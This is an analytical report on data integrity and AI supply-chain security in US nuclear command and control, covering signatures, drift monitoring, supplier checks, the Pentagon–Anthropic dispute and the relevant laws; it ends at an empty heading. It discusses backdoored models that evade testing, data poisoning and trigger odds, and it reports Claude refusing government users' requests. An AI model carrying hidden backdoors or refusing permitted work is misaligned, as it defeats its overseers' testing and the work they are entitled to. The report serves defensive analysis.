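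Quality thresholds reject or flag readings that are too noisy, too old or physically impossible. They can also catch mistakes that signatures miss. The NSA gives the example of a data feed that changes from miles to kilometres. Every number arrives intact, but software still set to miles will overstate each distance by a factor of about 1.6. A check on plausible speeds might expose the error, but if its limits are too narrow, it could also reject accurate readings of a new missile that is faster than any earlier one.

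Drift monitoring compares recent data with the data a model learned from. One common measure, the population stability index, sorts both into categories and calculates

PSI = Σ (p − q) × ln(p/q)

where p is a category's share of the recent data and q its share of the training data. By convention, a value below 0.1 means little change and one above 0.25 means a large change. Suppose that 70% of the training events were dim, 25% medium and 5% bright, and that the recent shares are 60%, 28% and 12%. The index is about 0.08, so the monitor would report little change although bright events had more than doubled. Launches would probably be among the bright events, so a warning system would need a separate alarm for each rare category.

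A drift alarm also does not reveal the cause of the drift. The sensor may be ageing, the adversary may have new missiles, or somebody may be altering the data. Retraining the model on recent data would be right if the missiles are new, but if the data has been altered, it could teach the model to treat false data as normal. Engineers should therefore find the cause before they retrain, even though the model will perform worse in the meantime.

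Keeping numbered versions of every data set makes mistakes easier to undo. If each model's record contains the hash of its training set, engineers can list every model trained on a given version. If an audit finds 40 mislabelled launches in version 12, for example, they can identify the affected models and roll back to earlier ones while they train replacements.

Rollback works only if an earlier version is sound. Poisoned data that entered the archive five years ago may be in all the stored versions, and a model from before the poisoning may not recognise newer missiles. Changing models in a crisis would also be risky, because officers would suddenly have to use a system that behaves differently. Running the older model alongside the current one would avoid a sudden switch and let officers compare their outputs, though both might share the same fault.

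### Delay, keys, old hardware and damage

Modern computers can check a digital signature in less than a thousandth of a second, but sending one can take much longer. Very-low-frequency radio, which reaches submerged submarines, carries at most a few hundred bits a second. At 300 bits a second, a common elliptic-curve signature of 64 bytes takes under 2 seconds to send. The smallest signature under ML-DSA, a standard designed to resist quantum computers, is 2,420 bytes and takes about 65 seconds. A 32-byte message authentication code, which uses a shared secret key, takes less than a second, so shared keys are attractive on slow links.

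Shared keys are harder to manage in a large network. If each pair of 250 NC3 systems had its own secret key, there would be 31,125 keys to deliver, protect and replace, though the real number would be smaller because most pairs never communicate. Digital signatures would need only 250 private keys, but every receiver would need a trustworthy list of the public ones. With either method, a key that expires unnoticed can make a working sensor appear unauthorized.

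Old equipment may lack the capacity for any of these controls. Cortino and Murphy write that NC3 equipment last received a significant upgrade in the 1980s and describe the system as a patchwork that grew over decades. Engineers can attach a newer device that signs an old radar's output, but the signature can reveal only changes made after the data reach that device.

In October 2026 the NSA announced that new commercial equipment for national security systems must support quantum-resistant cryptography from 2027, and that older systems that cannot support it must be phased out by 2030. Some NC3 programmes run past 2030. The successor to the E-4B, the aircraft from which a President could command a nuclear war, is not due until the mid to late 2030s, so the Air Force may have to replace communications equipment on an aircraft that is near retirement.

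AI has added to the pressure by finding flaws in cryptography. Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (July 2026) reported an attack that significantly weakened HAWK, a signature scheme designed to resist quantum computers but not yet in use. On 2 December 2026, the NSA and two other US offices said that AI companies had found weaknesses in some cryptography in current use, but that these posed no "immediate and widespread threat". The companies have not named the affected methods, but *AI Labs Have Reportedly Made a Breakthrough That Threatens Today’s Encryption* (Tangermann, 2026) cites a *New York Times* report that they include elliptic-curve cryptography, the basis of many signatures used today.

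The post-quantum replacements look sound so far. *AI 'encryption-breaking' discovery is not a threat, cryptographers say* (Martin, 2026) describes a new AI-found method for attacking ML-DSA with a quantum computer, but the attack would still need more operations than there are atoms in the universe. The security newsletter article *AI found critical cryptography flaws but the labs won't say where* (BagheeraAltered, 2026) reports that, according to the companies, the flaws in current cryptography do not affect the US post-quantum standards.

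If an adversary could forge signatures, the altered reading of 41 would pass as genuine. The adversary could also add a false record to an old archive and make it appear to date from years ago. A hash-linked log would still expose the insertion if several organisations had kept copies of the log's earlier hashes, because hashes do not depend on elliptic curves. Using two controls based on different mathematics therefore protects against a common-mode failure in the cryptography.

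Damage is the hardest condition to design for. NC3 has to work after nuclear explosions and cyberattacks, when the server that confirms identities may no longer exist. Cortino and Murphy note that upgraded communications rely on internet-like networks that may be unproven in such conditions. Devices can store credentials for use offline, but they cannot then be alerted if an adversary steals one. Credentials that last an hour might expire before they can be renewed in a long war, but extending them to a year would give an adversary up to a year to use a stolen one.

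### Blocking doubtful data or passing them on

A system that finds a bad signature or an implausible value can block the data or pass them on with a warning. Many industries have a safe choice. *Data Security Challenges in the Integration of IIoT and AI* (El-Khatib and Madani, 2026), a study of civil nuclear plants, describes how falsified readings could hide a dangerous rise in temperature or force an unnecessary shutdown. The shutdown would be expensive but is usually the safer mistake. Nuclear warning has no comparable safe choice, because ignoring a real attack and reacting to a false one could both be catastrophic.

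The "always/never" requirement makes the choice clearer for orders than for warnings. A crew should reject an order with a bad authentication code. Commanders can send each order by several routes so that a valid one still gets through. If a check wrongly rejects 1 valid message in 1,000, and errors on three routes are independent, the chance of losing all three copies is 1 in a billion. But if the errors come from an outdated key at the receiving end, the crew will reject all three copies, and the chance stays at about 1 in 1,000.

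Blocking is riskier for warning data. A damaged sensor reading may be the first evidence of a real attack, and an attack is exactly when damage is most likely. One reasonable division is:

| Data that fail a check | Response | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| An order to use nuclear weapons | Reject it and seek another copy | The result of obeying a false order is irreversible |
| A live reading with a bad signature | Keep it out of automatic calculations, but show it separately | It may be a damaged record of a real event |
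| A signed reading of poor quality | Give it less weight and show why | The source is probably genuine, though imprecise |
| An entry in a reference database | Use the last verified version and show its age | Old information is usually better than information of unknown origin |
| A training record | Block it until somebody has examined it | Training can wait |

An adversary could exploit either policy for live data. If the system blocks every reading with a bad signature, an adversary can cut off a sensor by corrupting a few bits of each message, which is much easier than forging a convincing reading. If the system displays these readings, the adversary can send thousands of them and overwhelm officers with warnings. The display could group the failures into one line, such as "312 readings from satellite 3 failed verification since 03:10". Officers would then know that they had lost a reliable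 view from that satellite, and they should not mistake that loss for evidence that there was no threat.

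## How models and software from outside suppliers are checked

A satellite reading can reach a command centre unaltered and still lead to a false warning if somebody has tampered with the model that interprets it. Armed forces seldom build such software entirely themselves. An AI system's supply chain consists of the people, data, code and equipment behind it, and somebody could change the system's behaviour at any point along that chain.

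Suppose a command centre wants a language model that summarises reports about missile forces. A company trains a general-purpose base model, partly on data from other firms. A contractor fine-tunes it on military reports and connects it to software libraries (ready-made code that many programs share). The system runs on chips in a data centre, and the supplier sends a new version every few months. The table is an inference from ordinary commercial practice, because no public document describes how NC3 operators buy AI.

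| Stage | What an outsider could do | What an insider or the supplier could do |
|---|---|---|
| Base model | Replace the file on a download site | Train in a hidden behaviour or a restriction |
| Third-party data | Publish or sell altered records | Relabel records or skip the checks on them |
| Fine-tuning | Infiltrate the firm that writes the examples | Add examples that teach the model to play down certain reports |
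| Software libraries | Contribute harmful code to a shared project | Alter the code that prepares the model's input |
| Chips | Sell counterfeit parts | Design in a hidden function |
| Hosting | Break into the data centre | Swap the model or change its standing instructions |
| Updates | Break into the supplier's release system | Send a version that behaves differently |

### Why nobody can read a model for intent

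In an ordinary program, a reviewer can look for a line that makes the software ignore launches from one base after a certain date. A model file consists almost entirely of numbers. A model with 7 billion parameters, stored at two bytes each, takes up 14 gigabytes, and the same instruction could be spread across millions of those parameters, with no single one encoding it.

In *Nuclear Security and the Nuclear Supply Chain*, a study of civil nuclear facilities, Lackner and Zarka (2025) distinguish open-source models, which anyone may study and change, from open-weight models, whose developers publish only the parameters. A buyer with the parameters can fine-tune an open-weight model but learns little about how it works.

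In 2022 the cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser and three colleagues proved, under standard cryptographic assumptions, that whoever trains a classifier can add a backdoor that no practical amount of testing will find. For some simple kinds of model, even an inspector who can see all the parameters could not find it. The proof rules out a general test that would clear any model from an untrusted supplier, though it does not show that anyone has planted such a backdoor.

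### What each check can miss

The available checks come mostly from commercial software, and it is not publicly known which of them NC3 operators use.

A supplier can sign a model file the way a satellite signs a reading. The buyer checks the signature on delivery and compares the file's hash each time the model loads, which exposes a swapped or damaged file. These checks don't detect changes made before signing. In 2020 the US company SolarWinds signed and sent out updates in which Russian intelligence had hidden malicious code. The signatures were valid, and up to 18,000 customers downloaded the updates. A customer who uses a model over a network can't make these checks, because the host keeps the file.

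A software bill of materials lists a program's components and their versions. When somebody finds a flaw in a library, engineers can search these lists for affected systems instead of examining every one. A bill of materials for AI would also list the base model, the data sets and the fine-tuning. Engineers could use it to find out whether two apparently independent models share the same base, and so might fail together. But the buyer has to trust the supplier to list everything, and an entry such as "web text, 2025" doesn't identify which of several billion pages were false.

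In a reproducible build, two teams separately turn the same source code into a program and check that the results match exactly. This can expose code that somebody added during packaging. In 2024 an engineer noticed that logins on a test computer took half a second too long, and traced the delay to a backdoor in XZ Utils, a compression library used in many Linux systems. Part of the attack was in the packaged release but not in the public source code, so comparing the release with an independent build could have revealed it.

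Large models are hard to reproduce exactly by retraining, partly because of rounding. In a common 32-bit number format, (100,000,000 + 1) − 100,000,000 gives 0, because the format has no room for the last digit, while (100,000,000 − 100,000,000) + 1 gives 1. Chips that work in parallel may add numbers in a different order on each run, and the small differences grow over a long training run. Engineers can force a fixed order, but this slows training, and a second team would still need all the data and a very expensive computer. A small infrared classifier is a much better candidate, since a government laboratory might retrain it in hours. An exact match would show that the supplier had used the stated data and code, but not that the data were sound, because retraining on poisoned data would reproduce the poisoned model.

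Acceptance tests check how a model or program behaves. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California describes how the Pentagon tests each new version of Anthropic's model, Claude, in its *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). The Pentagon and cloud companies give the model prompts that imitate real work, then compare its answers with baselines and with people's responses. Anthropic does not carry out or supervise these tests.

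An update can raise a model's average score and still introduce new mistakes. Suppose the old version answers 97% of 10,000 test cases correctly and the new one 98%. The new version's 200 mistakes could all be in cases that the old version got right. Testers should therefore list every newly wrong answer as well as the totals. Even that would probably miss a backdoor. If the trigger were a sequence of four words from a vocabulary of 50,000, there would be about 6 × 10¹⁸ possible sequences, and a million random tests would have roughly a 1 in 6 trillion chance of including it.

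The buyer can also freeze a version that has passed its tests and refuse automatic updates. This stops a supplier from changing the model without warning, but it preserves any backdoor already in the model, and the model's information about foreign forces goes out of date. The software libraries it depends on still need security patches, and a patch to the code that prepares the input can change the output of a frozen model.

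Escrow protects a customer against the loss of a supplier. The supplier deposits the model, its source code and its documentation with a third party, which releases them to the customer if the supplier fails or stops providing support. The model's parameters are enough to keep the current version running, but making a new version would also require the training data, the computers and people who know the system. A deposit may be incomplete if nobody has tried to run it. Escrow also does not show whether the model is safe.

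### The 2026 defence authorisation act

Congress has addressed some of these risks in the annual law that sets US defence policy. The Congressional Research Service's *Cyber and Artificial Intelligence Provisions in the FY2026 National Defense Authorization Act* (2026) summarises three relevant sections, which cover AI in general, not NC3 specifically.

Section 1513 orders the development of physical and cybersecurity requirements for the Pentagon's purchases of certain AI and machine-learning systems, and section 1512 requires a wider security policy for the department's AI. Purchasing requirements are probably the best place for many of the checks above, because a buyer has the most influence before signing a contract, and a supplier has little reason to write a bill of materials later if it never agreed to provide one.

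Section 1532 bars the department from using or acquiring AI systems from the Chinese developer DeepSeek, from the investment firm High Flyer, which owns it, or from China, Russia, North Korea and Iran. The Secretary of Defense may grant waivers case by case, for research and evaluation or for military activities such as counterterrorism. Applying the ban requires knowing which earlier models a system was built on, since an American contractor might fine-tune a Chinese open-weight model and sell it under a new name. The ban also does not protect against a foreign agent working for an approved supplier, or against false web pages in an American company's training data.

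Section 6601 requires the director of the NSA to develop guidance on defending AI against theft and sabotage by hostile states, covering weaknesses in the AI supply chain. Theft threatens integrity because an adversary with a copy of a model can practise deceiving it in private. The guidance is only advisory, so its effect depends on suppliers or purchasing officers acting on it.

The law's three sections aim mainly to prevent compromise. The *Secure and Accountable Military AI Act of 2026*, a Senate bill that Kirsten Gillibrand introduced in June 2026, would add a duty to report it. A supplier would have to tell the Pentagon within 72 hours of discovering a supply-chain compromise, or tampering with training data, stored model versions or update mechanisms, and within seven days of discovering a backdoor or similar weakness. The duty would apply only to suppliers of large models that the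 Secretary designates as significant for national security. The maker of a small missile classifier might not have to report anything, even though its model could matter more to a nuclear warning than a large one.

### The dispute over Anthropic

In March 2026 the Pentagon designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk in a dispute over two contractual limits on the use of Claude, covering lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans. The dispute did not concern NC3, but any buyer of AI for NC3 would face the same problem of who may influence a model that the armed forces have come to depend on. One of the two laws involved applies to "national security systems", a category that includes the command and control of military forces, so a designation under it could also keep a supplier out of NC3.

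US defence and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024. In late 2025 the Pentagon asked Anthropic to permit "all lawful uses". The company gave up most of its restrictions but kept two, saying that Claude was not reliable enough for autonomous killing and that surveillance law had not caught up with AI. Secretary Pete Hegseth then made two designations under separate laws, which led to two court cases.

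The government first argued that Anthropic could disable Claude or change its behaviour during a military operation. An internal memo described the contractual limits as an "operational veto". Within weeks, the government was arguing instead that it could no longer trust Anthropic not to secretly alter Claude in a future update to suit the company's own moral and policy judgements.

Anthropic replied that it could not access a deployed model. According to evidence the government did not rebut, Claude does not change once installed on the Pentagon's systems. Anthropic cannot see the prompts, alter the model or shut it down, and an update means replacing the whole model after new tests. The company had no technical way to enforce the two limits, which existed only in the contract.

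| | California case | Washington case |
|---|---|---|
| Law | 10 U.S.C. § 3252 | 41 U.S.C. § 4713, part of a 2018 supply-chain security act |
| Whose interference counts | "An adversary" | "Any person" |
| What counts | Sabotage, malicious functions or other subversion | Sabotage, malicious functions, extracting data or other manipulation |
| Ruling | For Anthropic, 27 August 2026 | For the government, 25 September 2026, by 2 to 1 |

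In California, Judge Rita Lin ruled that the law was aimed at covert acts, not at a supplier's open position on contract terms. She also found that the designation was unlawful retaliation for the company's public criticism. The government had conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other "black box" model. Lin noted in her order that the official record contained no explanation of why the Pentagon's own tests would fail to reveal hidden biases.

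In *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026), the D.C. Circuit appeals court reached the opposite result under the broader law. It noted that Anthropic trains restrictions into Claude, and that these had more than once stopped Claude from doing what government users asked. The majority accepted that Anthropic's intentions were good but said the definition "turns on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it," as quoted in Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026). When the company said it had no kill switch, the majority answered that the department could not go on using AI systems "trapped in amber", and that the company shapes each new version. Judge Karen Henderson dissented, arguing that the law covers deceptive and subversive acts, not the honest enforcement of a contract.

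The rulings conflict less than their outcomes suggest. The D.C. Circuit said it had "no quarrel" with Lin's conclusions under the narrower law. On the technical facts, Anthropic had the better case about the installed version, and the government had the better case about later versions, since a buyer who freezes a model must still replace it eventually. But buyers depend on every supplier of a trained model in this way, so that dependence doesn't explain why Anthropic was a special risk.

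The case also combined the problems of open restrictions and secret sabotage, which need different checks. Testers can find an open restriction by asking the model to do the forbidden task, although they may not foresee every legitimate request it will refuse. At least one of the refusals before the courts, at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, involved the ordinary commercial model, not the version made for national security users. Secret sabotage is much harder to find. The Pentagon could have answered Lin's point about testing by citing the published experiments in which backdoored models passed ordinary tests, though those results would apply equally to Anthropic's competitors.

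Thayer (2026), in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling*, defends the government on different grounds, arguing that Lin gave too little weight to the operational uncertainty that arises when a vital supplier reserves control over lawful military uses. That uncertainty is a good reason to choose another supplier, which Lin agreed the Pentagon was free to do, but it is weaker evidence that the supplier would tamper with its product.

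The designation under the 2018 act remains in force. On 13 October 2026, Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case, arguing that the ruling gives the Secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors (Bot Mutiny, *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label*, 2026). The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse listed the case as ongoing in mid-November. On 20 November, Morse predicted that the full court would probably take the case, because since 2018 it had reversed three major panel rulings that favoured the executive (*The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, 2026). The government was expected to appeal against the California decision (Axios, *Judge blocks Pentagon's Anthropic blacklist*, 2026).

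A supplier designated a supply chain risk may still have some influence on national security systems. According to the legal summary *Developments in Anthropic Challenges to Department of War Supply Chain Risk “Designation”*, the Justice Department said that Anthropic's designation under section 3252 would not stop a contractor from using Claude, under a general licence, to write software for such a system. A bill of materials that listed only the delivered components would omit the model used to write them.

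### Commercial models or government-built ones

A widely used commercial model has more testers than any government could employ. Customers and independent researchers report faults, and the supplier has a commercial reason to repair them quickly. When Claude refused some prompts at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, Anthropic worked with its partners and the agency to resolve the problem. In the 1980s, by contrast, NORAD often needed well over a year to change its own software. But these testers look for faults that matter to ordinary customers, and very few will test how well a model interprets a missile track.

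In return, the buyer lets the supplier decide what goes into the training data, when to retire a version and which requests the model should refuse. The buyer may also lose a model because of a decision by its own government. After the March designation, the Pentagon's chief information officer gave the department 180 days to remove Anthropic's products, and the agency that maintains US nuclear warheads told its teams to pause work that used the company's AI.

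Shared weaknesses, such as a flaw in a base model that several products use, are a more serious objection for nuclear warning. An adversary can also buy access to a commercial product, or download an open-weight one, and try inputs until one produces a wrong output. Government-built models are harder for an adversary to test this way, but fewer people test them for flaws, and insiders can still tamper with them. They also usually depend on commercial chips and public software libraries.

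Whether a government should build a model or buy one depends on the model's size. A classifier of infrared signals is small enough for a government to train on its own archive, rebuild independently and keep off outside networks. Few governments could build a large language model as good as the commercial ones. For intelligence summaries, a commercial model would probably be safer than a weaker one built at home, provided the government runs it on its own computers, freezes it after testing and checks it against a model with a different base. The government should also keep the previous version ready and have staff who still know how to work without either version.

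## Who is responsible for the data under United States rules and proposals

Even if the government trains its own warning model, no public US law makes a single office responsible for the training data. The military services run the sensors and buy most of the software, STRATCOM coordinates the system, and several councils and committees oversee parts of it. Since late 2024 Congress has passed rules on military AI, but they deal mostly with models and networks and do not specify who must correct a dataset after someone else has copied it.

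### Owners, coordinators and overseers

The commander of STRATCOM now comes closest to the single commander whom Hart and Goldwater recommended after the 1980 alerts. By 2018, according to Hays, the Secretary of Defense had made the STRATCOM commander the lead for the whole NC3 enterprise, and the Pentagon has since set up an NC3 Enterprise Center. Hays considers the arrangement incomplete because other organisations still hold too many of the responsibilities. The commander presumably cannot always order improvements to the data when they depend on other organisations' budgets and programme offices.

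The last column of the table is partly an inference, since internal Pentagon orders may assign duties that the public laws do not.

| Body | Main role | Influence over data |
|---|---|---|
| Military services | Buy, run and maintain the sensors, links and software | Hold the original recordings and, through programme offices, decide how to label and store them |
| STRATCOM and the NC3 Enterprise Center | Lead the NC3 enterprise | Can set requirements for systems that others own |
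| Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office (CDAO) | Oversees the testing and assurance of AI across the Pentagon | Can ask how a developer trained and tested a model |
| Nuclear Weapons Council | Brings together the Pentagon and the Department of Energy to endorse military requirements and trade-offs | Little direct influence |
| Council that oversees the national leadership's command and communications system | Reviews the yearly cyber assessment of nuclear command and control | Can comment on weaknesses that the assessment finds |
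| Congress | Writes the rules, provides the money and receives reports | Can require an owner, a test or a deadline |

Certification applies to systems more than to data. Before new software may run on a military network, an official has to grant an "authorization to operate". The official mainly judges whether the system is secure enough, so a classifier trained on wrong labels could pass. Section 1521 of the fiscal 2026 defence act sets mandatory timelines for authorizing cloud-hosted software, according to the Congressional Research Service.

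### A mislabelled dataset shared by two programmes

When one programme copies another's data labels, no one may be responsible for errors in them. Suppose a Space Force programme keeps 5,000 infrared recordings to train a missile classifier, with 400 labelled "space launch". Staff using an outdated rocket catalogue mislabelled 40 of the 400, which were tests of a new ballistic missile. A radar programme in another service copies the labels and matches them with its own recordings of the same events. Both classifiers learn to treat the new missile as a harmless rocket, so infrared and radar warning would fail together.

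Eight months later, the Space Force team finds the mistake, corrects its labels and retrains its model. Nobody tells the radar team, which keeps using the old copy. The copy's hash still matches the version the radar team received, so an integrity check does not detect the mistake.

The Space Force team made the mistake but has fixed its own product. The radar team trusted an official source. The agency that issued the catalogue may not know that anyone used it for training, and STRATCOM would suffer the consequences but owns neither programme. Similar gaps in responsibility can arise whenever one organisation uses another's data.

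| The data move | What the public laws leave open |
|---|---|
| From one service's programme to another's | Whether the first programme must send its corrections to the second |
| From an intelligence agency to a warning programme | Which side checks that the labels suit the new use |
| From research to operations | Who re-examines data that a laboratory collected for an experiment |
| From a conventional command to a nuclear one | Whether the change of use requires a new review |

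Section 6603 of the fiscal 2026 act also calls for separate standards for the intelligence agencies to use in testing publicly available AI models in classified settings. When a dataset passes from an intelligence agency to the Pentagon, it may therefore stop being covered by the agency's tests before anyone has decided how to apply the Pentagon's.

### What the recent AI laws require

Section 1638 of the fiscal 2025 act is the only AI provision discussed here that is specifically about nuclear weapons. It states a policy that the use of AI "should not compromise the integrity of nuclear safeguards". It mentions the functioning of weapons, the validation of communications from command authorities, and the principle that people must take positive action to carry out a presidential decision on nuclear use. Validating communications protects the integrity of orders, but none of the three covers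 the accuracy of warnings. Both classifiers could miss the new missile without breaching the policy, because people would still make the decisions.

The fiscal 2026 act, which became law on 18 December 2025, contains more detailed rules for the Pentagon as a whole. Section 1504 creates a working group on data ontology. An ontology is an agreed vocabulary for the things a database describes and the relations between them, such as what counts as a launch and how a launch relates to a missile type. The group is meant to make data easier to exchange and decisions more effective. A shared vocabulary would prevent two programmes from using "space launch" in different senses, but it would not reveal that 40 recordings have the wrong label, and easier exchange could spread the error faster. The group could reduce that risk by requiring every shared record to include its owner, version and source.

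Section 1512 of Congress's *FY2026 National Defense Authorization Act* (2025) gave the Secretary of Defense 180 days, until 16 June 2026, to develop and implement a security policy for the department's AI. The policy must cover each system's whole life and set standards for governance, testing, auditing and monitoring. The Secretary also had to give the two Armed Services Committees a review of existing practices by 31 August, including their gaps and the use of unauthorised AI software.

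It is unconfirmed whether the department issued the policy on time. The section does not require the department to publish either document, so outsiders may not see either one.

The Congressional Research Service lists data poisoning among the risks that the policy under section 1512 must address. Section 1512 names model tampering, prompt injection, supply-chain attacks and several other threats, but not data poisoning. The term does appear next to counterfeit parts in the purchasing rules of U.S. Congress' *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1513*, so the summary may have combined the two sections. The omission probably matters little for deliberate attacks, because section 1512 also requires protection against "corruption and unauthorized manipulation". It matters more for honest mistakes. An outdated catalogue, for example, involves no attack or unauthorised change, so the policy would cover it only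 if "corruption" includes accidents.

Section 1533 comes closer to the problem. U.S. Congress' *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1533* (2025) creates a team to develop a standard way of assessing AI models across the Pentagon. The head of the CDAO leads it, and its members include the chief AI officers of the services and the combatant commands, of which STRATCOM is one. The timetable is:

- 1 June 2026: the Secretary establishes the team.
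- 1 January 2027: the Secretary names "functional leads", organisations with the expertise to set assessment standards in their fields.
- 1 June 2027: the team completes the assessment framework.
- 1 January 2028: the department finishes assessing its major AI systems.

The framework must require documentation of how developers built each model, which could include the origin of the training labels. It must also let the department rely on assessments by other federal agencies. That would avoid duplicate work, but the department could repeat another agency's mistake if that agency had tested the model with the same faulty data.

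A warning classifier might fall outside the compulsory assessment because a "major" system must have at least 500 users in the department each year, and a specialised tool in a warning centre might have only a few dozen. NC3 software would easily meet the other conditions, which concern the harm a compromise could cause and the support of military work. A widely used platform that summarises intelligence would be more likely to qualify. The team's general guidelines, which must set the level of assessment according to risk, could still cover the smaller tool, so the department could choose to assess it anyway.

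Section 1535 creates an AI Futures Steering Committee to shape the Pentagon's strategy for advanced AI, study its effects and identify the resources it needs. The committee could recommend funding for labelling and record-keeping, but it has no obvious role in correcting a particular dataset.

The AI sections, 1512 and 1533, rely on deadlines, reports and briefings, and neither makes funds depend on compliance. Congress used a stronger method in section 1509 of the same act, which limits funds for a project that links the sensors and commanders of conventional forces until the Secretary provides a framework for guiding investment and measuring progress.

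The fiscal 2027 bill may change these rules. Lawmakers were still considering additions to it on 3 December 2026, The Washington Sun reported in *Lawmakers Look for Trump's Approval to Move on Stricter AI Chip Export Controls*. An earlier text from the House Armed Services Committee would add at least three weapon platforms to a demonstration of near-real-time monitoring, extend the demonstration to September 2028, and test such monitoring in command-and-control systems. The monitoring could expose an intruder or a failing component, but a mislabeled recording would look normal.

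### Reports on nuclear command and control

Older laws deal with the nuclear system directly. Section 492 of the U.S. Code's *Title 10, Armed Forces* requires STRATCOM's commander and three other senior officials to assess the nuclear systems they are responsible for, and to do so every even-numbered year. The criteria include safety, security, reliability and performance. Data accuracy is not a separate criterion, though an assessor could treat it as part of reliability.

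Section 499 of Title 10 of the U.S. Code requires the commanders of STRATCOM and Cyber Command to assess every year whether the nuclear command and control system could keep operating through a cyberattack. Each commander must state how confident they are that the deterrent would withstand the most capable attackers, and their report must explain the technical basis for its conclusions. The report goes to the Chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, then to the oversight council and the Secretary, who must send it to Congress within 90 days of its submission.

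The same law requires senior defence officials to brief the Armed Services Committees every quarter on any intrusion or anomaly in NC3, or to confirm that there was none. An "anomaly" is a "malicious, suspicious or abnormal cyber incident" that may threaten national security. Officials would probably have to report the changes to the 40 labels if an intruder had made them, but probably not if tired staff had made them by mistake, although the classifiers would learn the same error. It is doubtful whether even the faulty chip of June 1980 would count as an anomaly. The committees could therefore receive an accurate notice of "no anomalies" even though neither classifier could recognise the new missile.

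Section 1512 of the fiscal 2024 act (unrelated to the 2026 section with the same number) also created a team of senior officers from the services, STRATCOM, the NSA and other agencies to plan the cyber defence of NC3. The plan must use zero trust, data on the behaviour of devices and networks, and rapid investigation of signs of intrusion. The team will end in October 2028 unless the Secretary extends it. Its job is to protect the systems that hold the data, so mislabelled data would be outside its main task.

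Section 499a of the U.S. Code makes two cost-estimating directors responsible for collecting and storing cost, programme and technical data on nuclear forces and on the laboratories and plants that make warheads. Other offices must provide the data promptly on request, and contracts must set standards for data collection. The law has no rules for warning data or training labels, but it shows that Congress can name a data holder, require sharing and set a standard for suppliers in a page of text. Comparable rules for training data would also need a duty to tell everyone who has a copy about corrections.

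### Four proposals compared

The main public proposals come from two US non-governmental organisations, the Federation of American Scientists (FAS) and the Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI).

The Federation of American Scientists memo *Develop a Risk Assessment Framework for AI Integration* is the most specific about who should do the work. It proposes that five organisations write a joint framework: STRATCOM, two Pentagon policy offices, the research agency DARPA, and the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), which maintains warheads. The CDAO and STRATCOM would then apply it.

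The Federation of American Scientists (FAS) held two meetings with the non-profit Future of Life Institute. Its *Artificial Intelligence, and Nuclear Command, Control, and Communications* (2025) reports on a workshop of 30 specialists, who knew of no agreed US guidance or metrics for deciding where AI belongs in NC3. FAS's *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Risks* (2026) lists policy options and followed a larger meeting in February 2026.

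The Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI) wants governments to add AI to nuclear fail-safe reviews, which periodically examine nuclear weapons and related systems for weaknesses that could lead to accidental or unauthorised use. Congress required the US Secretary of Defense to charter an independent review of this kind, according to the European Leadership Network's *Global nuclear fail safe meeting summaries and related documents*. The review ended in 2024, and Congress received a briefing, according to NTI's *Advancing Nuclear Fail-Safe Reviews*.

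| Proposal | Scope | Owner | Method | Enforcement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FAS memo | AI in NC3 and in the care of warheads | Five organisations write the framework; the CDAO and STRATCOM apply it | Performance tests, trials with operators under stress, simulated attacks | Advice to the Nuclear Weapons Council |
| FAS 2025 workshop | AI in NC3 | NC3 organisations and "relevant agencies" | Guidelines, metrics and comparison with solutions that do not use AI | None specified |
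| FAS 2026 report | AI in all nuclear-related work | The government, working with developers, operators and laboratories | Tests for each use, incident reports, new approval when a tool changes function | Congressional oversight and reporting requirements |
| NTI fail-safe reviews | Nuclear weapons and related systems | Each nuclear-armed state, using independent reviewers | Periodic, comprehensive review | A legal mandate, if the state adopts one |

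The memo's performance tests could make the mislabelled dataset harder to find. The memo rightly calls for test data that resemble real operations. But if testers took their cases from the same 5,000 recordings, they would prefer a classifier that repeated the 40 mistakes, which would score 100%, to one that recognised the new missile every time, which would score 99.2%. To catch the error, they would need labels from an independent source, and the memo's tests for false output, human reliance and security do not include such a check. The memo would, however, let the CDAO and STRATCOM see the assessments of both programmes. If the framework also required the hash of each training set, they could notice that both programmes had used the same label file.

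The 2025 workshop's most distinctive recommendation is to compare AI with other changes that might achieve the same result, such as simpler technology or a new doctrine that gives leaders more time. For the radar programme, the first question would be whether it needed a trained model at all. If a rule-based program could track the new missile as well as a trained model, using it would keep the wrong labels from doing harm there, but the comparison would not expose the error in the Space Force's data. Some of the workshop's complaint is out of date, because section 1533 has started a general process for assessing models. The public laws still lack a set of measures specific to NC3.

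The 2026 report's recommendation of "firebreaks" fits this failure best. These would prevent a support tool from gradually moving into a more dangerous function without new review, testing and policy authorisation. If officials extended the recommendation from tools to datasets, the radar team would have to justify its new use of the labels before training began. Incident reports could then carry the correction from one programme to the other, provided that a labelling mistake counted as an incident.

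The report also warns against assuming that general methods for checking AI will work in nuclear settings. Participants described models as "spiky", meaning very good at some tasks and unexpectedly poor at others, which makes a general certificate hard to interpret. This is a good reason not to rely on section 1533 alone, but the section is still useful because the same documentation of training data would help in any setting.

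An independent fail-safe review could follow the dataset through both programmes, even if neither had a reason to look beyond its own work. The Nuclear Threat Initiative argues that AI may invalidate old assumptions behind such reviews, such as that people can adequately test a system and that it will behave largely as designed. But a review completed in 2024 could not have examined a label file created in 2025, and the file's users might wait years for the next review. A fail-safe review is therefore better suited to discovering that nobody is required to send out corrections than to finding a particular mistake.

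Hays suggests a method that could work between reviews, in which cleared specialists would flag, annotate or revise an AI system's output and the system would keep a record of each version. A radar analyst who recognised the new missile in an old recording could challenge its label. The correction would still need a route to the Space Force programme, or the same problem would occur in the opposite direction.

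The most direct remedy would be a register of datasets, with duties for those who label and copy them. Whoever first labels a dataset would have to notify every registered user of corrections, and whoever copies it would have to check that it suits the new purpose. In the example, the Space Force team would be responsible for failing to send the notice, and the radar team for relying on the catalogue without checking its age.

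### Objections and replies

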